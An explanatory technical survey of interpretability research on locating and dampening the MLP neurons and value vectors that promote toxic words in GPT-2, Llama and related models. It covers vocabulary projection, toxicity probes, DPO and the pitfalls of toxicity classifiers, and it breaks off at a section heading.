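# Finding and suppressing the neurons and value vectors that promote toxic text in language models

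## How an MLP layer promotes words, and how toxic output is measured

Language models sometimes produce toxic text, such as insults, slurs and threats. They learn to do this from their training data, much of which comes from the web, and even harmless prompts can lead to it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models inoffensive sentence openings and had each model continue every opening 25 times. For about half of the openings, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

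Developers usually deal with toxic output by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Other researchers look for the individual neurons and weight vectors that make abusive words more likely, then weaken, subtract or delete them and leave the rest of the weights alone. This approach requires a way to work out how a single neuron affects the model's chance of producing a given word. The arithmetic of the MLP layer, one part of the network, makes this possible, at least approximately.

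### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token and passes through a series of layers. In GPT-2 medium, the vector has 1,024 numbers and there are 24 layers. In each layer, attention heads first bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it.

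After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream x by an output embedding matrix E, which has one row e_w for every token w. The dot product e_w · x is the logit of w, a raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(e_w · x) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(e_u · x) over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

An MLP layer consists of a matrix of input weights, a non-linear function f and a matrix of output weights. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write its output as a sum:

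MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, with m_i = f(k_i · x)

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. The key vector k_i holds the neuron's input weights, and the dot product k_i · x is large when the residual stream points the same way as the key. The function f turns that dot product into the activation m_i. The value vector v_i holds the neuron's output weights, and the layer multiplies it by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 24 MLP layers with 4,096 neurons each, so it adds 98,304 scaled value vectors to the residual stream for every token, most of them tiny.

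The function f in GPT-2 is GELU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, never lower than about −0.17. A neuron whose key does not match the input therefore still adds a small negative multiple of its value vector. This effect is negligible for one neuron but may not be when summed across tens of thousands.

Llama, Gemma and Mistral, the model families in several of the later studies, use a gated version of the layer. It has two input matrices, W_1 and W_2, and multiplies their results entry by entry (written ⊙) before applying the output matrix W_V:

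MLP(x) = (f(W_1 x) ⊙ W_2 x) W_V

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, show that the same sum still describes this layer, with a different activation:

m_i = f(k_i · x) · (u_i · x)

Here k_i and u_i are the i-th rows of W_1 and W_2. Entry-by-entry multiplication never mixes neurons, so the gate still produces exactly one number per neuron, and the output matrix multiplies that number by v_i as before. The second factor, u_i · x, can be large and negative, so a gated neuron can subtract a large multiple of its value vector, which a GPT-2 neuron cannot. In Llama, a value vector that points towards abusive words therefore makes the output more abusive only on inputs that give it a positive activation. Llama-3.1-8B also has many more candidates to search, with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all.

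### The effect of one neuron on one token

Suppose a neuron adds m_i v_i to a residual stream x. The logit of token w goes from e_w · x to e_w · x + m_i (e_w · v_i), and because the exponential of a sum is a product, Geva and colleagues get

p(w | x + m_i v_i) ∝ exp(e_w · x) · exp(m_i e_w · v_i)

The neuron multiplies the token's unnormalised probability (its weight before the division by Z) by exp(m_i e_w · v_i).

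If an insult w has e_w · v_i = 2, an activation of 1.5 multiplies the insult's weight by exp(3), about 20.1. An intervention that cuts the activation to 0.5 reduces this factor to exp(1), about 2.7. If the insult starts at a probability of 1% and the neuron doesn't change any other token's weight, the full activation raises the insult's probability to about 17%, the reduced activation raises it to a little under 3%, and zeroing the neuron returns it to 1%.

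Geva and colleagues describe a positive product m_i (e_w · v_i) as raising the probability of w and a negative one as lowering it. Strictly, this is true only of the unnormalised weight of w, because real value vectors also change the weights of other tokens. If the same neuron promotes a second insult much more strongly than the first, Z also grows, and the first insult can lose probability even though its own factor is above 1.

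The dot product e_w · v_i depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. In this method, called vocabulary projection, they multiply v_i by E and sort the tokens by score. The top tokens often share a recognisable theme. The activation m_i depends on the input. Since only the product m_i v_i reaches the residual stream, permanently halving the value vector has the same effect as halving the activation on every input, and researchers can intervene on either one.

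Contributions from different neurons add up in the logit, so their factors multiply. One neuron that adds 3 to the logit of an insult gives a factor of 20.1, and so do a thousand neurons that add 0.003 each. The formula is equally consistent with both, and much of the later disagreement about "toxic neurons" is over which is closer to what real models do.

This derivation treats the neuron's output as if it went straight to the output matrix. In GPT-2, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream first, so adding one vector also changes the scale of everything already in it. Geva and colleagues leave normalisation and bias terms out of the derivation, but report a separate check in which their findings hold with normalisation put back. Leaving out the later layers probably matters more. A neuron halfway up the network adds to a vector that a dozen further layers take as input, so changing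 its activation also changes theirs, and the exponential factor covers only the direct path. Geva and colleagues leave the interplay with attention heads to future work, and say that value vectors may carry meanings in combination that none of them carries alone. The factor is therefore a prediction of what an intervention will do, which has to be tested by generating text from the altered model and scoring it.

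### Prompts and labelled comments

The standard prompts come from Gehman and colleagues. They took sentences from a large corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored each sentence with an automatic toxicity classifier, and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so they needed to oversample the upper quarters. They then split each sentence in half, into a prompt averaging about 12 tokens and the human author's continuation. Of the 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 scored as toxic on their own.

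Much of the work on neurons and value vectors uses only the hard "challenge" subset of this collection. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five of their unmodified models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. Geva and colleagues use 1,225 prompts, but Yang and colleagues use 1,199, as does *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The other 26 may be missing from the public release, since TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the public data, *real toxicity prompts*, lists 99,442 prompts rather than the full 100,000.

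Many of the challenge prompts are already abusive. Others invite a swear word because they contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". Scores on the subset therefore describe a model near its worst, and they probably reflect swearing more than politely worded contempt. The small version of GPT-2 was also one of the five models used to select the prompts, so the subset consists of prompts on which a close relative of GPT-2 medium had already produced toxic text.

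A second dataset is a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, published for a public competition in 2017. Lee and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, use 561,808 of these comments to train a toxicity probe, a linear classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic text using the model's internal vectors.

### Scoring toxicity and fluency

The most common classifier is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw has run since 2017. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgement. On 100 human-written web documents, they agreed with its toxic/non-toxic labels 88% of the time, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with its scores. Agreement fell to 80% and the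 correlation to 0.65 on 100 texts generated by GPT-2, the kind of text that detoxification studies need to score.

Researchers disagree about what a given score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. A score of 0.7 would then be a probability only if half of all comments were toxic. A fall in the average score from 0.5 to 0.25 is still evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the model has become half as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also collect evidence of bias. Early versions scored sentences like "I am a gay man" as toxic just for naming an identity, and the service tends to miss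 hatred that contains no offensive words.

Detoxify, the classifier in Yang and colleagues' study, is a fine-tuned version of the text model BERT that anyone can download and run. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and they warn in its documentation that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. Other studies in this area use a classifier fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a text model closely related to BERT.

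Even with a single classifier, studies summarise the scores differently. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report an average score over the prompts, while Geva and colleagues report the share of continuations that score above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues introduced two worst-case measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25.

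A model that answered every prompt with a row of full stops would do splendidly on all of these, so researchers also check that it still writes normally. Perplexity is the usual check:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token in a reference text)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better. The reference text is normally Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Some papers leave off the exponential and report log perplexity.

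The second check, F1, uses 2,000 Wikipedia sentences as prompts and compares the model's continuations with the real ones. Precision P is the fraction of generated tokens that occur in the real continuation, recall R is the fraction of the real continuation's tokens that the model generated, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Unmodified GPT-2 medium scores only 0.193, because a sentence can continue sensibly in many ways. A sharp drop in F1 suggests that the model has been damaged, though a steady score is only weak evidence that it hasn't. Both checks use encyclopaedic prose, so they may not detect damage to dialogue, arithmetic or reasoning.

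### Why scores do not carry over between studies

Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both measured GPT-2 medium without any intervention, on the same 1,199 prompts. Their F1 scores are identical, and the perplexity of 21.7 in the first study is equivalent to the log perplexity of 3.08 in the second. But the toxicity score is 0.453 in the first study, which used Perspective, and 0.545 in the second, which used Detoxify. Differences in how the two teams generated text could explain part of the gap. Still, a reader comparing the two tables might credit an intervention with a 0.09 reduction that came from changing classifiers. Scores from different classifiers cannot be compared, so an intervention's effect can be measured only within one study, using one classifier.

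Perspective scores from different years have a similar problem, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023, and the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (They reported a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%.) They also rescored stored outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place for low toxicity.

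Such a check will not be possible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of service. New applications for access closed in February 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline for existing text but does not cover new text from altered models. From 2027 on, anyone comparing a new intervention with an older Perspective result will have to rerun the older method and score both with another tool.

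### Direct preference optimisation

The fine-tuning method that serves as the main point of comparison is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs pairs of texts: for each prompt x, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Training adjusts the model π_θ to minimise

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]

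where E is the average over the pairs, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the trained model, relative to the frozen copy, favours preferred continuations over rejected ones. Only the gap between the two terms counts, so the loss can fall even if both continuations become less likely. Nothing in it refers to neurons or directions, and what DPO changes inside the model is a separate empirical question.

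For toxicity, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of preferred and rejected continuations from Wikitext-2 prompts. The preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation. For the rejected text, they steered GPT-2 towards abuse with their toxicity probe, which was trained on Jigsaw's comments. Yang and colleagues used the same method. Jigsaw's idea of toxicity therefore shapes the probe that picks out the neurons, the examples that DPO learns to avoid, and the classifier that grades the results, whether that is Perspective or Detoxify. A method could score well and still miss kinds of abuse that Jigsaw's annotators did not label.

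## Finding value vectors that promote toxic words

Vocabulary projection turns every value vector into a ranked list of tokens. Even a vector of random numbers produces one, and people readily see themes in a few dozen words. Before using the method to look for toxic vectors, researchers needed to know whether the lists from real value vectors have clearer themes than those from random vectors.

### Themes in randomly chosen value vectors

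Geva and colleagues had graduate students in natural language processing annotate ten random value vectors from each layer of two models. These were the small, 12-layer version of GPT-2 (120 vectors) and WikiLM, a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text (160 vectors). For each vector, an annotator read the 30 highest-scoring tokens, looked for patterns shared by at least four of them, and marked each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). Because WikiLM's vocabulary contains many names, its patterns could also consist of names. Some themes were obvious, as in a GPT-2 vector whose top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

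As a control, the study included ten artificial vectors per model, whose entries were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real vectors. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens of real value vectors belonged to a pattern, compared with 16% for the artificial vectors. In WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

The annotators found patterns in random vectors about 40% as often as in real ones. The gap is much wider for semantic patterns, which covered 24.9% of the tokens from GPT-2's real vectors and 4% of those from random ones. This is good evidence that many value vectors have a theme, although the control consists of only ten lists per model. It is weaker evidence about any particular vector, since nearly two-thirds of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed many patterns, because the lists come without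 context and contain word fragments, rare words and words with several meanings. In this experiment, they did not look for toxic vectors or test whether the vectors change what the model writes.

The annotators also read projections of whole MLP outputs, the sums of all the scaled value vectors in a layer. The patterns they found covered 46% of the tokens in GPT-2, but most of these patterns were punctuation and common words such as "the". Without those patterns, the share fell to 11.8%, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. Single vectors are therefore easier to interpret than the sum the model uses. In GPT-2 medium, even the ten largest contributions in a layer typically make up only about 5% of the total, measured by the length of each scaled vector.

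Reading the lists works for a quick search. In less than five minutes, Geva and colleagues picked ten vectors with words like "safe" and "thank" near the top of their lists, and they later amplified these vectors to make the model's output less toxic. But annotators averaged 8.5 minutes per list, and at that rate reading every list for GPT-2 medium would take almost 14,000 hours.

### Ranking value vectors with a toxicity probe

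Lee and colleagues found a way to shortlist the vectors automatically. They ran Jigsaw's labelled comments through GPT-2 medium and took the residual stream at the last layer. They averaged it over all token positions, so that each comment became a single vector x̄ of 1,024 numbers. On 90% of these vectors they trained a toxicity probe:

P(toxic | x̄) = softmax(W x̄)

On the remaining 10%, the probe classified 94% of comments correctly. This accuracy is hard to judge because Lee and colleagues do not give the share of toxic comments in the data. If 90% of comments were harmless, a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would be right 90% of the time.

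The probe's weights W form a vector of the same length as a value vector, so the same arithmetic applies to both. Projected onto the vocabulary, W has swear words and sexual insults at the top. To find the value vectors that point the same way, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of each one with W:

cos(v_i, W) = (v_i · W) / (|v_i| |W|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They ranked all the value vectors by this number and kept the top 128.

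The ranking uses cosine similarity with the probe vector W because a neuron that adds m_i v_i to the last-layer residual stream changes the probe's raw score by m_i (v_i · W). A vector with a high cosine therefore moves the model's internal state towards the states that toxic comments produce. But the cosine leaves out the length of the value vector and the activation m_i, so a top-ranked vector may contribute very little. The ranking would also produce a top 128 even if the model contained no toxic vectors, so the real test is the next step, which projects the top vectors onto the vocabulary to see whether they promote toxic words.

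The projections show several kinds of hostile language. Lee and colleagues number layers from 0 and identify each vector by its layer and neuron:

- **Layer 19, neuron 770** promotes swear words such as sh*t and f*ck, along with "garbage" and "trash".
- **Layer 12, neuron 771** promotes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense", words of contempt that could appear in a newspaper editorial.
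- **Layer 19, neuron 1438** promotes sexual vocabulary, including "missionary", a word with an innocent meaning as well.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the vectors encode different dimensions of toxicity, or different contexts in which it appears in the training data. They ran the same search on Llama-2-7B and again found vectors for swearing and for sexual language.

### Directions that the toxic vectors share

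Many of the 128 vectors overlap, since several of them promote the same few swear words. To find what they have in common, Lee and colleagues stacked them as the rows of a matrix A, with 128 rows and 1,024 columns, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD):

A = Σ_j s_j a_j b_jᵀ

Each b_j is a direction in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and s_j measures how strongly the set of vectors extends along it. b_1 captures as much of the vectors' total squared length as any single direction can, b_2 captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each direction summarizes the value vectors of many neurons and need not match any one of them. The signs are arbitrary because reversing both a_j and b_j leaves their product unchanged, so a researcher has to choose the sign that puts the toxic words at the top.

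In Lee and colleagues' decomposition, b_1 projects to swear words and "losers", b_2 to sexual terms such as "intercourse" and "nude", and b_3 to "girlfriends" and words about women's bodies. They attribute b_3's gendered character to the dataset and the model.

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, also with 128 vectors but with a newly trained probe. Their b_1 again projects to swear words, but b_2 projects to milder insults such as "stupid" and "idiots", and sexual terms appear only in b_3. Toxic language seems to occupy several directions in both studies, but what each direction represents depends on details of the procedure. This is unsurprising, because when two values of s_j are close, a small change in the set of vectors can rotate the corresponding directions into new mixtures.

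Yang and colleagues decided not to use these directions to classify neurons. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed along at least one of the three directions and against at least one other, and took this as evidence that a neuron can be toxic in one respect and anti-toxic in another. But a random vector is equally likely to point along or against each direction, so it has a 25% chance of pointing along all three or against all three, and a 75% chance of a mix. The result is therefore what we would expect if most value vectors had nothing to do with toxicity, and it doesn't show whether the strongly toxic ones are inconsistent. Instead of choosing neurons, other researchers build a toxic subspace from paired toxic and non-toxic texts.

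### How many toxic value vectors there are

Lee and colleagues report similar results with cut-offs other than 128. Yang and colleagues used 256 to allow for larger models. A fixed cut-off can't show how many toxic vectors a model has, so they also projected each candidate onto the vocabulary and examined its ten nearest tokens. They counted the vector as toxic only if GPT-4o judged at least one of those tokens to be toxic, for example a swear word, a slur or a sexual term.

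| Model | MLP neurons | Probe accuracy | Vectors that pass the ten-token test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 95.6% | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 92.6% | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 239,616 | 96.1% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 91.0% | 14 |

Yang and colleagues call these vectors a smaller subset, and the counts make most sense if that subset was drawn from the top 256 in each model. Otherwise, only three of Gemma's almost a quarter of a million neurons would have a swear word or sexual term among their ten nearest tokens.

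Llama-3.1-8B has nearly five times as many neurons as GPT-2 medium but less than an eighth as many vectors that pass the test. Yet the four unmodified models have similar average toxicity scores on the challenge prompts, all between 0.488 and 0.545, with GPT-2 only slightly above the rest. The number of value vectors with a visible swear word is therefore a poor guide to what produces toxic text in the larger models.

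The test is also debatable. One of the Llama vectors that passed has "waste", "trash", "garbage", "junk" and "wastes" at the top, so it looks like a vector about rubbish. One of Gemma's three has "yes", "ridiculous", "absurd" and "ludicrous". The GPT-2 vector for "delusional" and "hypocritical" would probably fail a test based on swear words, slurs and sexual content, even though it ranks near the top by cosine similarity. A count of toxic value vectors therefore depends on both the model and the judge's idea of a toxic word.

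### Anti-toxic value vectors

Anti-toxic value vectors point against the probe W, so they fall at the opposite end of the ranking from vectors that point along it. Yang and colleagues took the vectors most similar to −W, multiplied them by −1 and projected them onto the vocabulary. Several produced lists of swear words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reversed vector of neuron 14671 in layer 25 projects almost entirely to variants of f*ck and sh*t.

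Since E(−v) = −Ev, the tokens at the top of the list for −v are the ones at the bottom of the list for v. If these tokens are swear words, a positive activation of the neuron lowers their scores, but it doesn't necessarily promote polite words. Anti-toxic vectors therefore differ from the ones that Geva and colleagues picked for words like "safe" and "thank", which promote pleasant words without necessarily suppressing unpleasant ones.

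In GPT-2 medium, the anti-toxic vector with the fourth-highest similarity to −W projects to "harmful", "worse", "unfavorable" and "disturbing" when its sign is reversed. These words are negative, but they aren't swear words and are hardly abusive, so the probe's direction appears to include some general negativity as well.

A negative activation reverses a value vector's effect, so an anti-toxic vector promotes swear words. This hardly matters in GPT-2, where negative activations are always tiny, but about half of all neurons in the gated models (Llama, Gemma and Mistral) had a negative average activation on the challenge prompts. In a gated model, a value vector can promote swear words at either end of its token list, depending on the sign of the activation. This could be one reason why so few vectors in these models passed the ten-token test, which covers only the top of the list.

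### A direction built from ten words

Training a probe requires labelled comments. Yang and colleagues also tried a direction that needs none. They chose five toxic tokens (f*ck, sh*t, cr*p, d*mn and a**hole) and five harmless ones ("hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome"), averaged the embeddings of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average embedding of the toxic tokens) − (average embedding of the harmless tokens)

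In models like Gemma, which use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, v_i · d is exactly the amount by which one unit of v_i raises the average logit of the five swear words relative to that of the five friendly words, if we ignore normalisation. Ranking value vectors by this number amounts to vocabulary projection with only these ten words. The idea for d came from noticing that the trained probes already lie close to toxic tokens in the embedding space. Edits based on d reduced toxicity almost as well as edits based on the probe.

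The direction d depends heavily on which ten words are chosen, though not on the judgement of Jigsaw's annotators. It contrasts swearing with greetings, so it probably captures informality as well as hostility. Its construction includes no examples of contempt in polite language or hatred of particular groups.

### Where vocabulary projection misleads

A short list of top tokens can hide most of what a neuron does. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) assume that most neurons mix several concepts. They measure how concentrated a projection is by its kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest stay near the average. They also examined vectors that another team had previously selected for having a single clear concept. The median vector in that set had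 a higher kurtosis than about 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and about 95% in OLMo-7B. Vectors with one clear theme therefore seem to be uncommon.

Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weight vector w into simpler parts. It rotates w into a new vector v and adjusts the rotation to minimise

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where z is the projection of v onto the vocabulary. The first term favours a v that affects only a few tokens strongly, the second keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them. The method then masks the tokens it has found and starts again, for 50 rounds per vector. Avrahamy and colleagues could remove one of the resulting parts and disable the matching behaviour while leaving the neuron's other functions largely intact.

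They did not study toxicity, but their results have fairly clear consequences for it. Zeroing a neuron because of the swear words at the top of its list also removes whatever else it promotes. A search of the top ten or 30 tokens may also miss a neuron that mainly promotes other words but promotes swear words too. In the annotation study, GPT-2 vectors had 1.1 concepts on average, but that counts only the concepts a reader could see in 30 tokens.

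How readable a vector's projection is also depends on its layer. A vector from an early layer may be in a format that only the later layers can use, and the last layers can be just as hard to read. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) computed a toxic direction for each of GPT-2's 24 layers and projected it onto the vocabulary. The directions from layers 13 and 14 gave swear words, while layer 0 gave "ften", "Painter", "proper" and "nce", layer 22 gave single letters, and layer 23 gave words like "and" and "the".

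In some models, even early-layer value vectors project to readable lists of tokens. The annotators found themes in every layer of GPT-2, and the value vector most similar to Gemma-2-2B's toxicity probe is in layer 4, with "idiot" and "moron" near the top of its list. Avrahamy and colleagues consider projection valid in Gemma's early layers because the model uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose input and output embeddings differ, they chose middle-to-late layers. An unreadable list from an early Llama layer is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is unrelated to toxicity.

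Even in a suitable layer, a token may be too short to interpret. The top tokens of Lee and colleagues' Llama-2 vectors include "bast", "dou", "org", "lub" and "pen". Next to a swear word, "bast" looks like the start of an insult, but it could also begin "bastion", and "org" could begin "organisation". A reader who already expects a toxic vector will read these fragments as toxic.

Other tokens rank high for reasons unrelated to meaning. The score e_w · v grows with the length of e_w, so a token with an unusually long embedding can rank high for many different vectors. Some tokens that are rare in the training data have such embeddings, and Avrahamy and colleagues mask these "glitch tokens" before running their method. A similar effect may explain the stray fragments in Yang and colleagues' probes. The top token for Gemma's probe is "rungsseite", a piece of a German word, and the top tokens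 for Llama's include "en", "kommen" and "iyah" among the swear words.

### From a toxic direction to a cause

A probe that recognises toxic comments gives a direction that correlates with toxicity. The model may not use that direction to produce toxic text, and a value vector that points along it may hardly ever be active. Yang and colleagues took the 100 neurons in GPT-2 medium whose value vectors were most similar to the probe and measured their average activations on the challenge prompts. Most of the averages were slightly negative, so most of these neurons were, on average, pushing very weakly against toxic words, even on these prompts. An average over 20 generated tokens can hide a brief spike just before a swear word, so some of the neurons may still matter at that point, but a high cosine similarity doesn't show that they do.

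Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested what vocabulary projection can predict. Their sample included 2,560 MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model describe each neuron from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in its projection, then compared that description with one based on texts that activate the neuron.

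To test the descriptions on inputs, a second model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. Descriptions from vocabulary projection passed 71.2% of the time and those from activating texts passed 85.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. To test the descriptions on outputs, the researchers amplified the neuron and, separately, two random neurons, then had a judge model pick which of the three sets of generated text matched the description. Vocabulary projection did better than activating texts on this test.

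This supports using projection to predict what a neuron promotes when it is strongly active. Projection is less reliable for predicting which text activates the neuron. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a component that promotes words about war responds to business text, where phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" appear. A neuron whose value vector promotes "trash" might likewise activate mostly on sentences about refuse collection.

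They call projection a correlative method because it doesn't involve changing the model and observing the result. There is also causal evidence for the toxic vectors. Subtracting one of them during generation lowers toxicity. When Lee and colleagues took a model that DPO had detoxified and enlarged the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons tenfold, its toxicity returned to the original level. So a handful of these neurons can produce toxic text if activated strongly enough, but this doesn't show that they are the main source of it in an unmodified model.

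Searches that start from activations rather than weights have found toxicity in other layers. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) compared neuron activations in Qwen-2.5 on the ParaDetox dataset, which pairs toxic sentences with neutral rewordings. The largest differences were in MLP layers 1 to 5, whereas the GPT-2 vectors that Lee and colleagues list come from layers 12 to 19. This could be because the models differ, or because a search based on a last-layer probe favours vectors written in the format of the last layer. The two approaches may also be detecting different things. A layer 2 neuron that activates on an insult in the input could help the model recognise abuse but have little direct influence on whether the model writes any.

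## Finding neurons that respond to toxic text

Researchers can also identify neurons by their responses to text, rather than by their output weights as in vocabulary projection. They run toxic and harmless sentences through a model and look for neurons that respond more strongly to the toxic ones, which they call expert neurons.

### From sentiment to toxicity

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back to Radford and colleagues (2017), who found "sentiment neurons" in language models. Changing the values of these neurons made the generated text more positive or negative.

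In 2022, Suau and two of his later co-authors extended the search to any concept that a set of example sentences can define. They ranked neurons by how well each one distinguished sentences containing the concept from sentences without it. They then fixed the output of the top k neurons at the average of their peak responses to the concept:

z_m ← average of z_m over sentences that contain the concept

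The model then tended to write about the concept, with little effect on perplexity. They also mentioned that setting the same neurons to zero did not remove a concept from the output, but they published no measurements. Both results can be true because forcing a neuron on can be enough to produce a concept even if the model has other ways of producing it, and zeroing the neuron leaves those intact. For toxicity, the whole aim is removal, so *Whispering Experts* measured it.

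### Scoring a neuron as a classifier

Suau and colleagues defined toxicity with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments. For each neuron m, the procedure is:

1. Run sentence i through the model and record the neuron's response z at every token t, before the non-linearity. For a hidden unit in GPT-2, this is the dot product of its key vector with its input, plus a bias.
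2. Keep only the largest response: z_m^i = max over t of z_{m,t}^i.
3. Treat the resulting 2,500 numbers as the scores of a toxicity classifier, and measure how well they rank toxic sentences above non-toxic ones.

This involves no training, because the neuron itself is the classifier. The measure of its quality is the AUROC, which compares every toxic sentence with every non-toxic one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the toxic sentence scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

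Take an invented neuron and six invented sentences:

| Sentence | Label | Largest response |
|---|---|---|
| You stupid liar | toxic | 4.1 |
| Shut up, you idiot | toxic | 2.6 |
| People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote | toxic | 0.9 |
| I felt stupid for missing the train | non-toxic | 1.8 |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | non-toxic | 0.7 |
| Thanks for fixing the link | non-toxic | 0.3 |

Pairing each toxic sentence with each non-toxic one gives nine pairs. The toxic sentences with scores of 4.1 and 2.6 rank above all three non-toxic sentences, and the one with a score of 0.9 ranks above two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The neuron misranks only the pair that combines politely worded contempt with a harmless use of "stupid", so it may well be detecting rude words rather than hostility. Even so, it would rank among the best experts in a real model. Suau and colleagues plot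 a dampening factor for each neuron, which is a simple function of its AUROC. These factors imply a top AUROC of roughly 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the model. Among the models they compare, the top expert is strongest in Mistral-7B and weakest in GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

The 2022 work used average precision instead. To compute it, one goes down the list from the highest score and, at each toxic sentence, notes what fraction of the sentences so far are toxic. In the example these fractions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average is 0.92. If each non-toxic sentence appeared four times, a fifth of the sentences would be toxic, as in the Jigsaw set. The AUROC would still be 0.89, because the neuron would rank 32 of 36 pairs correctly, but the average precision would fall to 0.81, because the last fraction would be 3/7. A random classifier's average precision would also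 fall, from about 0.5 to about 0.2, whereas its AUROC is always 0.5. Suau and colleagues switched to AUROC for this reason. When they zeroed the top neurons in MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the two rankings gave similar results.

Suau and colleagues count every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 as an expert, a threshold so low that half of all neurons responding at random would pass it. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, the AUROC of such a neuron has a standard error of about 0.014. The search covers 655,360 units in MPT-7B, and if they all responded at random and independently, the best would still reach about 0.57. An AUROC of 0.51 could therefore easily be due to chance, while 0.85 is far too high for that. The dampening rule they build on these scores allows for this by barely dampening the weakest experts.

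Keeping only the largest response also means that one swear word can give a long, friendly comment the same score as a sentence of pure abuse. Longer sentences have more chances to produce a high maximum, so if the toxic and non-toxic sentences differ in length, some neurons could score above chance because of length alone. The method also selects only for high responses, so a neuron whose response drops sharply at an insult may never enter the ranking. But in a gated model, a large negative value can affect the output as much as a large positive one.

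### Which units count as neurons

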